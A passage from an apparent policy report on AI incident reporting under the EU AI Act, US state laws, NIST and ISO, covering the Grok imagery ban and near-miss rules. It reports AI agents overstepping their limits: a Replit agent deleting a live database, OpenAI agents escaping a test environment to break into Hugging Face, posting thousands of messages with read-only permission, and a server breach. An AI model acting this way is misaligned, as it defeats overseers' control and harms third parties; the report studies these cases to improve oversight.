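| Grok images | No: not high-risk | Probably | No | Yes |
| Replit deletion | No: not high-risk | Probably not | No | Yes, if data counts as property |
| Medicare breach | No: not high-risk, and unreleased | Disputed | No | Disputed |

**Williams.** Under the Act's wording, police who arrest someone based solely on a face match breach Article 26(10), an EU rule that protects fundamental rights. The arrest would then be a serious incident, and the police would have to tell the software's supplier, which would report it. Under the draft guidance, one arrest is not "large scale", but one of the draft's examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds, so the supplier might have to report if it knew of other false matches. The supplier could also blame the police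 for ignoring the warning on the match, but that argument is weak because the warning shows that people foresaw officers treating a match as proof.

**Raine.** A single death is too small to be a systemic risk, but it is on the list of serious incidents, so the duty to report covers more than the duty to reduce risk. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. If the standard in Article 73 also applied to general-purpose models, a reasonable likelihood of a causal link would be enough to require a report. In California and New York, the closest category is loss of control causing death. SB 53 does not define that phrase, and it poorly describes a chatbot whose safeguards weaken over a long conversation.

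**Grok** generated millions of sexualised pictures of real people, which plausibly breaches EU data protection law on a large scale. But xAI could argue that there was no "incident", because the draft guidance describes one as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and Grok gave users what they asked for.

**Replit.** Article 55 would place any duty on the developer of the underlying language model, and Replit was only that developer's customer. The harm to property was also probably not serious, because Lemkin could restore the data.

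The Medicare breach involved breaking into a server, which is not on the Act's list of harms. In separate guidelines, the Commission includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that those guidelines are not binding. The exclusion of unreleased models makes coverage more doubtful. Under the OECD definition, the breach would count only if someone could identify an actual harm.

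OpenAI faced the same uncertainty three times in 2026. In July its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company reported this to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Herbosch and Bastians, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), think it did, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported.

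The second case was the takeover of the German website in May, when OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages despite having permission only to read. A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, states that the company had not reported this incident. The spokesperson's statement is the better evidence, though he did not name the provision under which OpenAI had filed. Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) finds that the event does not obviously match any of the four harms the Act lists.

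OpenAI filed no report on the third case. Independent researchers alleged that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The reports the Commission had received therefore probably did not give a full count.

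### What changes if near misses count

Counting near misses would change only the last two rows of the table, because someone had already suffered harm in the other three cases.

Under Article 55, the Medicare breach would become reportable unless the exclusion for unreleased models applied. An agent that can run commands on a government server could have altered or deleted the data on it. The Replit deletion might also qualify, since the loss could have been permanent. In California and New York, the effect would depend on the drafting. If legislators removed the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the clause on loss of control, the clause would probably cover the Medicare breach.

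No result under Article 73 would change, because neither system was high-risk and a wider definition of "incident" would not extend the article to systems outside its scope.

The argument for including near misses is that a failure that was harmless once could be disastrous if it happened again. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Developers may already hold some of this information. Hennis describes how companies use near misses to identify systemic risks under the EU's code of practice, and may have to reassess their safety framework or update a model's report after one. They only have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so the authorities could learn much more by requesting the near-miss records that companies should already keep.

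A near-miss rule would also have to state whether a researcher's demonstration counts. The Agent Incident Registry has 303 records without realised harm, and only 23 of them are attacks or failures observed in real use. A rule that included demonstrations might mostly collect findings that security researchers publish anyway. Companies have little reason to publicise real near misses, so the low count doesn't show that they are rare.

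### Lessons from nine other industries

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes each system by seven design choices. The last column applies the same scheme to Article 73.

| Design choice | Options | Article 73 |
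|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Both |
| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments and others | Providers report to national authorities |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights; security only if one of the listed harms follows |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Harm |
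| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | The authority knows who reported |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Regulatory action within seven days, and notice to the Commission |

The first row shows a potential problem for the AI Act. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. People report mistakes more freely if they do not expect a fine, while accountability depends on the possibility of one. But the Commission's draft guidance lists both early warning and accountability among the aims of Article 73. Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems may be necessary.

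US aviation shows how this can work. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential reports from pilots and other staff and removes identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does regulate them, normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported to NASA within ten days. An AI equivalent could let engineers report near misses to a body with no power to fine their employer, while reports of serious harm would still go to the regulator.

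The case studies also support collecting reports from many kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. By one estimate, its systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of those reports and added details to another 7% from other sources. Eight of the nine industries have official or other reporting systems as well as independent databases like AIID.

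Article 73 relies far more on providers. That is a weakness if outsiders usually notice AI failures first, as they did in 95% of the AIID incidents studied by Mumtaz and colleagues. But people affected by an AI system can complain to the authorities under another article of the Act, and California must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents.

Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with robust reporting. Their study therefore shows how established reporting systems work, but not how often attempts to create them fail or how much reporting has improved safety in each industry.

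### The case against wide reporting

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, objects mainly to the noise and cost of reporting, though it gives no estimate of the cost. BSA (2025) argues that if companies had to report every time a model "hiccups", authorities would find it harder to spot the serious cases. None of the rules compared here requires such broad reporting. The Commission's draft lists misclassifications and temporary downtime as examples of incidents, but a provider must report them only if they lead to one of the four serious harms.

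The objection is stronger against a broad near-miss rule. If every ChatGPT user who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent counted as a near miss, OpenAI would have to file more than a million reports a week, based on its estimate of how many such users there are. Regulators could avoid this by requiring regular totals for common events and individual reports only for unusual ones, such as an agent that leaves its test environment.

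BSA also warns that companies would have to report the same event under several laws. The exceptions in Article 73 prevent some duplicate reports, but the European Commission acknowledges in its draft that a fault in an AI system in a lift or a toy may require reports under both the AI Act and product safety law. A shared form would reduce the work and still give authorities the same information.

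Liability is harder to deal with, because a company may fear that its report will help a regulator fine it or a victim sue it. The EU's code of practice states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the Commission's reporting template says the same, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may make an uncertain company more willing to report, but it does not give the company immunity, and the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Full immunity would be a poor answer for incidents in which someone died, because it would protect negligent companies. The aviation model avoids this by excluding accidents and crimes from its protection.

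Wider reporting can also expose private information. Investigators need logs to reconstruct what a chatbot or an agent did, and these may contain users' health details, business records or confessions. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names may not be enough, since researchers have shown ways to identify people in anonymised data. A first report rarely needs the logs. The provider could describe the failure, preserve the logs and release relevant extracts only if the authority opens an investigation.

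## Changing a framework to close a gap

The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the Grok incident. The ban closed a scope gap, which is a kind of gap that only new text can close. Other kinds need different remedies.

### The ban on AI-made sexual abuse imagery

In the 2024 text of the AI Act, the duties most relevant to the Grok incident were about labelling, but a correctly labelled picture would have done the same harm. The European Parliament and Council therefore added two prohibitions to Article 5. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law permits the activity, for instance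 in police work or safety testing.

A new paragraph 1a sets out who breaks the law:

- A provider does so by releasing a system intended to make such material.
- A provider also does so by releasing any other system that foreseeably and repeatably produces the material without significant technical modification, if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
- A deployer does so only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

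The rule on safeguards matters most for a general tool like Grok. Examples in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or others report, so a record of earlier incidents could help a regulator show that a company failed to act.

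The ban would still cover only part of the Grok incident. Many users asked for pictures of women in bikinis, and the recitals exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. The estimate of 3 million images is for sexualised pictures in general, so it does not show how many the ban would have covered. Private users also remain outside the Act, though prosecutors may be able to charge them under criminal law, which the ban does not change.

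#### From incident to ban

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, without the ban |
| Late December 2025 | Grok begins posting sexualised images on X |
| March 2026 | The Council adds a ban to its negotiating position |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators for the Parliament and Council reach a deal |
| 8 July 2026 | The two institutions sign the amending law |
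| 27 July 2026 | The law enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply |

The ban passed quickly because a suitable bill was already under way. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and the Parliament each added a version of the ban to a proposal to simplify the Act. The resulting amendments were the Act's first formal ones since its adoption in June 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A separate bill would probably have taken longer, as the original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

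Neither the amending law's 47 recitals nor the Commission's announcement of the ban mentions Grok. The recitals refer only to the widespread use of systems that generate such material and to "nudification" applications. The link to Grok comes from press coverage, such as The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*, which reports that lawmakers had pushed for a ban since the Grok controversy and that the Parliament refused to accept a deal without one. The dates fit that account, but apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, so the controversy may have done more to make a ban urgent than to suggest the idea.

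One day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but if the sites stay online, a performance gap will have replaced the scope gap.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that, as a first step, the Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The guidelines explaining the ban are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply before they know the Commission's final interpretation.

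### Standing routes for changing the AI Act

Parliament and the Council can amend any part of the Act, but two articles also provide for routine changes.

Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission's power to do this runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

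The Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight areas that Annex III already covers and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. When assessing that risk, the Commission must consider harm that such systems have already caused, including harm documented in reports to authorities. Incident records could therefore directly support an addition.

Article 7 limits the Commission to the eight existing areas, which affects what it could do about the cases mapped by hand. It could propose adding AI tutors for children, because education is one of those areas, but it could not add coding agents that control live databases, because software development is not. It also could not have used Article 7 to add the ban on abuse imagery, because the article does not cover the prohibitions in Article 5.

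Under the 2024 wording of Article 112 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must consider once a year whether the Annex III list and the Article 5 prohibitions need amending, and report its findings to the Parliament and the Council. A wider evaluation, due by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, includes whether Annex III needs new areas. These reviews can lead to a proposal but do not themselves change the Act.

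The recitals of the amending law mention the yearly review of Article 5, but the Commission's own proposal did not include the ban. This suggests that the ban came more from political pressure than from the review.

### Listing a use, a harm or a capability

Lawmakers can close a scope gap by adding a use to a list of covered uses, by requiring companies to prevent a foreseeable harm, or by basing duties on what a model can do. The table shows how each approach applies to the four incidents for which the 2024 text had a scope gap.

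| Incident | Listed use | Foreseeable harm | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine v. OpenAI | Only if the list covers how people use a chatbot, whatever its declared purpose | Yes: OpenAI's systems were flagging self-harm messages | Possibly, if the duties cover harm to individuals |
| Grok images | Only if the list includes general image editors | Yes: "nudify" apps had shown the risk | Possibly, but much simpler tools can do the same |
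| Replit deletion | Yes, if lawmakers had thought of it | Yes: the agent could write to a live database | Only if the duties extend to companies that build on others' models |
| Medicare breach | No: OpenAI had not released the model | No, for the same reason | Only if the duties begin before release |

With a list, a company can check before release whether its product is covered, and a regulator can act before anyone suffers harm. But lawmakers have to predict which uses to include, and a company can stay off the list by describing its product in general terms.

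A duty to prevent foreseeable harm covers more of these incidents, but its effect depends on which harms a court finds foreseeable and which safeguards it finds adequate. The new ban reduces that uncertainty because it concerns one narrow kind of material with few lawful uses. Harmful advice is much harder to regulate this way. Information about a lethal dose of a medicine may help a nurse but endanger a suicidal teenager, so a duty to prevent all such harm could push companies to block useful answers.

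Duties based on a model's capability suit dangers that grow with that capability, such as breaking into computer networks, and they also apply to uses that nobody predicted. They work poorly where small models can cause the same harm as large ones, as with editing photographs to make people appear undressed.

The Medicare breach calls for a different change, because the Act excludes models before their release. Lawmakers could end that exclusion once a model in training can act on the open internet. Most laboratory research would stay exempt, but developers who train agents on live websites would face new costs. Regulators would also need a way to learn about models that no outsider has seen.

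### Binding law and voluntary standards

Binding law can close a force gap because it also covers companies that would never adopt a voluntary framework. But lawmakers can postpone it, as the EU did with the duties for Annex III systems. During the delay, a bank that follows the NIST framework may manage the risks of its credit-scoring system better than one that waits for the Act.

Voluntary texts can also cover more systems than laws do. NIST's framework already applies to coding agents and unreleased models, which lawmakers left outside the Act's high-risk duties. Nobody has to follow the framework, but governments and customers can require it without rewriting the text. They can, for example, make it a condition of a contract, although this binds only the companies that want the contract.

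Another option is to put the duty in law and the technical detail in standards. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, describe how the parts could fit together:

1. Laws and policies set the basic requirements, such as fairness.
2. Standards turn each requirement into specific criteria.
3. Assessment procedures define how to test a system against those criteria.
4. Tools and metrics carry out the tests.
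5. Certification confirms the result.

If a layer is missing, companies may have a legal duty but no agreed way to show that they have met it. For incident reporting, Agarwal and Nene found problems at every layer. Few laws required reports, and there was no agreed standard for defining or recording incidents. They also found no common method for rating severity, few automated tools and no certification.

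The model is useful as a checklist, but there is little evidence that completing all five layers reduces harm. Agarwal and Nene treat their two case studies, on fairness and incident reporting, as validation, although the studies only sort existing laws, standards and tools into the layers. Even in the more developed case, fairness, the Indian standard they discuss covers only tabular data and supervised learning, which excludes chatbots. The standard also uses a scoring method that Agarwal helped to devise.

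Linking law to standards also has a political drawback. Companies supply many of the experts who write technical standards, so they gain influence over what a legal duty means in practice.

### Logs, complaints and audits

To close a performance gap, a framework needs a regulator that can find and punish the failure, and to close an evidence gap, it needs records that show what happened. The 2026 amendment addressed both by strengthening the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The office now also supervises most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and systems built into very large online platforms. That would cover ChatGPT and Grok. Replit built its agent on other companies' models, so national authorities would normally supervise it.

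For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can:

- order a company to give access to a system and explain how it works;
- order it to keep relevant data and documents;
- inspect its premises in the EU;
- appoint outside experts and auditors;
- impose daily penalties on a company that does not cooperate.

It must also publish its decisions on non-compliance, with the company's name and any fine. Researchers who map incidents could use these decisions to replace many "unknown" ratings with official findings.

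An order to keep data cannot recover logs that a company never made or has already deleted. A standing duty to keep logs would solve that problem, but the Act imposes one only for high-risk systems. If the duty had also covered agents that can change files or use other people's computers, the logs would have helped to explain the Replit deletion. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving technical records, such as an agent's actions and any changes to its permissions, and organisational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were in place. The objections are the cost of storage and the risk to users' privacy.

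Complaints can reveal problems that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. These were operational faults, so the share may differ for discrimination or psychological harm. Under the amended Act, a complaint can prompt the AI Office to use its powers even before it opens a formal investigation, and the office now has an online complaint tool. But people who do not know that an AI system affected them, such as borrowers rejected because of a hidden score, will still not complain.

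An auditor can examine records that a journalist never sees. Mumtaz and colleagues want a larger role for independent auditors, civil society groups and affected communities because outsiders already find most of the incidents in their sample. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a lenient one. The AI Office avoids part of that problem because it appoints the auditors, and it can recover its costs from companies that broke the rules.

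The same amendment also made some evidence harder to compare. The 2024 text required the Commission to adopt a binding template for post-market monitoring plans, but the amended text requires only guidance with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Companies can adapt their plans to their own organisation, but regulators and researchers lose a required common format.

#### The OECD's common reporting criteria

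The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. It has 29 criteria in eight groups:

- incident metadata, such as the date and a description;
- details of the harm;
- people and the planet, including who was affected;
- economic context, such as the industry;
- data and input;
- the AI model;
- the system's task and output;
- other information.

Only some of the criteria are mandatory, so a reporter with little technical knowledge can still file a report. Sidhu and colleagues note that the framework uses the same definition of an incident as the OECD's monitor. The OECD intends the framework as a benchmark for different countries and industries.

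If regulators adopted the criteria, researchers could combine reports from several countries without recoding them, which would make incidents easier to count and compare. The criteria would do less to reveal performance gaps, because none of the eight groups is devoted to the safeguards a company had or whether they worked. Regulators could add two fields, one for the control that should have prevented the harm and another for the evidence that it operated.

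The criteria also do not require anyone to report incidents. *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a presentation by the MIT researcher Thompson that NIST hosts on its website, lists reliance on voluntary disclosures and media reports among the gaps that NIST might help close. NIST can write guidance on reporting, but only a law could make companies follow it.

### Two proposals for a unified framework

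Two proposals from 2026 would combine the requirements of several frameworks, in quite different ways.

#### The four-phase compliance framework

Mumtaz and colleagues call their proposal the Proactive AI Governance Compliance Framework. It has four phases:

1. Before release, the organisation classifies the system's risk, assesses its effects on personal data and checks it against the NIST framework.
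2. During use, it monitors performance and fairness, with alerts when results move away from an agreed baseline.
3. It prepares for incidents by writing response plans, naming the people responsible and deciding in advance what would trigger a shutdown.
4. It scores its compliance with all the frameworks together and uses the lessons to improve the first phase.

Deciding on shutdown triggers in advance is sensible and fits the Replit and Medicare incidents well. The evidence for the projected benefits is much weaker. Mumtaz and colleagues base the projected jump in compliance with the AI Act on the 24 incidents that organisations detected themselves, and they use the same incidents to project that alignment with the NIST framework would rise from 60% to over 95%. None of those organisations is known to have used the four-phase framework.

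The 24 incidents are not a random sample, and the comparison behind the projection is partly circular. Even in a random sample, 21 successes out of 24 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 69% to 96%. Mumtaz and colleagues describe the projection as a reason to prioritise monitoring, and leave trials in real organisations to future research.

The three tiers into which the framework sorts systems also have problems. Tier 2 makes the first three phases mandatory, including continuous monitoring, but also describes monitoring as only "recommended". Tier 3, which has the lightest requirements, includes human-computer interaction problems. MIT's risk taxonomy puts overreliance on AI and unsafe use in that category, so a case like Adam Raine's could end up in the lowest tier. Mumtaz and colleagues based the tiers on differences in non-compliance rates, which do not measure how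 badly people were hurt.

#### The single control library

Dhiman's register of controls would serve as a single library for the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Each control links to its sources in the three frameworks and to the documents that show the organisation carried it out. The controls fall into eight domains, including data quality, human oversight and monitoring after release.

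An organisation would first list its AI systems and record each one's legal category. It would then choose controls for that category, decide what evidence would serve all three frameworks, and update the library as the rules change. For example, one risk assessment of a hospital tool that prioritises scans for a radiologist could supply evidence for all three frameworks, but the organisation would still record a separate verdict on the tool's risk under each framework.

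Those separate verdicts are the main advantage over the four-phase framework, in which good results elsewhere could mask a legal breach in the combined score. Dhiman also published the library in machine-readable form with a version history, so users can trace changes such as the delay to the high-risk duties.

The library mainly reduces duplicate work. It can narrow an evidence gap inside a company, but regulators and researchers gain nothing unless the company shares its records. It also cannot close a scope gap, because a library built from three frameworks contains no control that all three lack. Dhiman proposes to test the library on real systems by measuring how much duplication it removes and how many gaps it detects. Another test would be to check whether any of its controls would have stopped past incidents.

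### Revising the NIST and ISO texts for AI agents

The known instructions for revising NIST's AI Risk Management Framework do not concern agents. Dhiman, writing in mid-2026, mentions a proposed profile for agents that can use tools, but it comes from community efforts, not NIST. He concludes that the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act all address agents only partially.

NIST has done more on agent security. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single-agent and multi-agent systems. In January 2026 it asked the public for advice on securing agents. Controls on permissions could help even when there is no attacker, as in the Replit case, but they would not cover when a company should inform a third party whose server its agent had entered.

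According to Dhiman, ISO/IEC 42001 has stayed stable while ISO adds companion standards around it. ISO normally reviews a standard within five years of publication, so it would review this one by the end of 2028. A companion standard can appear sooner, but a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 does not automatically have to follow it.

The incidents mapped by hand suggest three changes. NIST could state in Manage 2.4 that a written instruction does not count as a way to stop an agent if the agent can still carry out the forbidden action. ISO could require companies to test whether an agent can exceed its permissions, which its verification control currently leaves to them. It could also extend its control on communicating incidents, which covers a system's users, to anyone whose systems an agent has affected. These changes would create force gaps for companies that ignore both texts, but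 auditors would at least have something definite to check.

### The case against writing new rules

Opponents of new AI rules have a good argument that existing laws already covered these incidents. Data protection law and the Digital Services Act applied to the Grok images, product liability law gave Adam Raine's parents a claim, and Australia already had offences for breaking into computers. These general laws do not depend on what a provider calls its product or on whether a model is "general-purpose". Courts have also interpreted many of them for years, but nobody yet knows how a judge will interpret "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in the new ban.

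The EU partly accepts this argument. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it can limit the AI Act's duties for regulated products because other EU product laws protect people at least as well. Such limits would spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice.

Unifying the frameworks could also remove useful differences. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between definitions of an incident, where inconsistency causes legal friction, and systems for classifying incidents, where variety can help because each system is used to answer a different question. Variety may also help among frameworks. A privacy regulator and a product safety regulator look for different faults in the same chatbot, and one may notice what the other misses. If both used a single checklist, both could miss a fault that the list omitted.

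The last objection is that lawmakers write rules for the incident they have just seen. The ban on abuse imagery would not cover a fake video of a neighbour shouting racist abuse, even though the technology and the humiliation are similar. By the time lawmakers add that case, people may be using AI to harm each other in some other way. A long list of bans could also lead companies to think that anything missing from it is allowed.

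These arguments are weaker where general law acts only after the harm, as in the Raine case, or fits the facts poorly, as in the Medicare and Replit cases. A narrow new rule is easier to justify in such cases, especially if lawmakers define the harm clearly and do not tie the rule to one product.

The case against new rules is weakest for duties on record-keeping and complaints, which would remain useful even if general law covered every incident. A court hearing a product liability claim needs the same logs as an AI regulator, and a complaint can reveal a harm that no legislator predicted.
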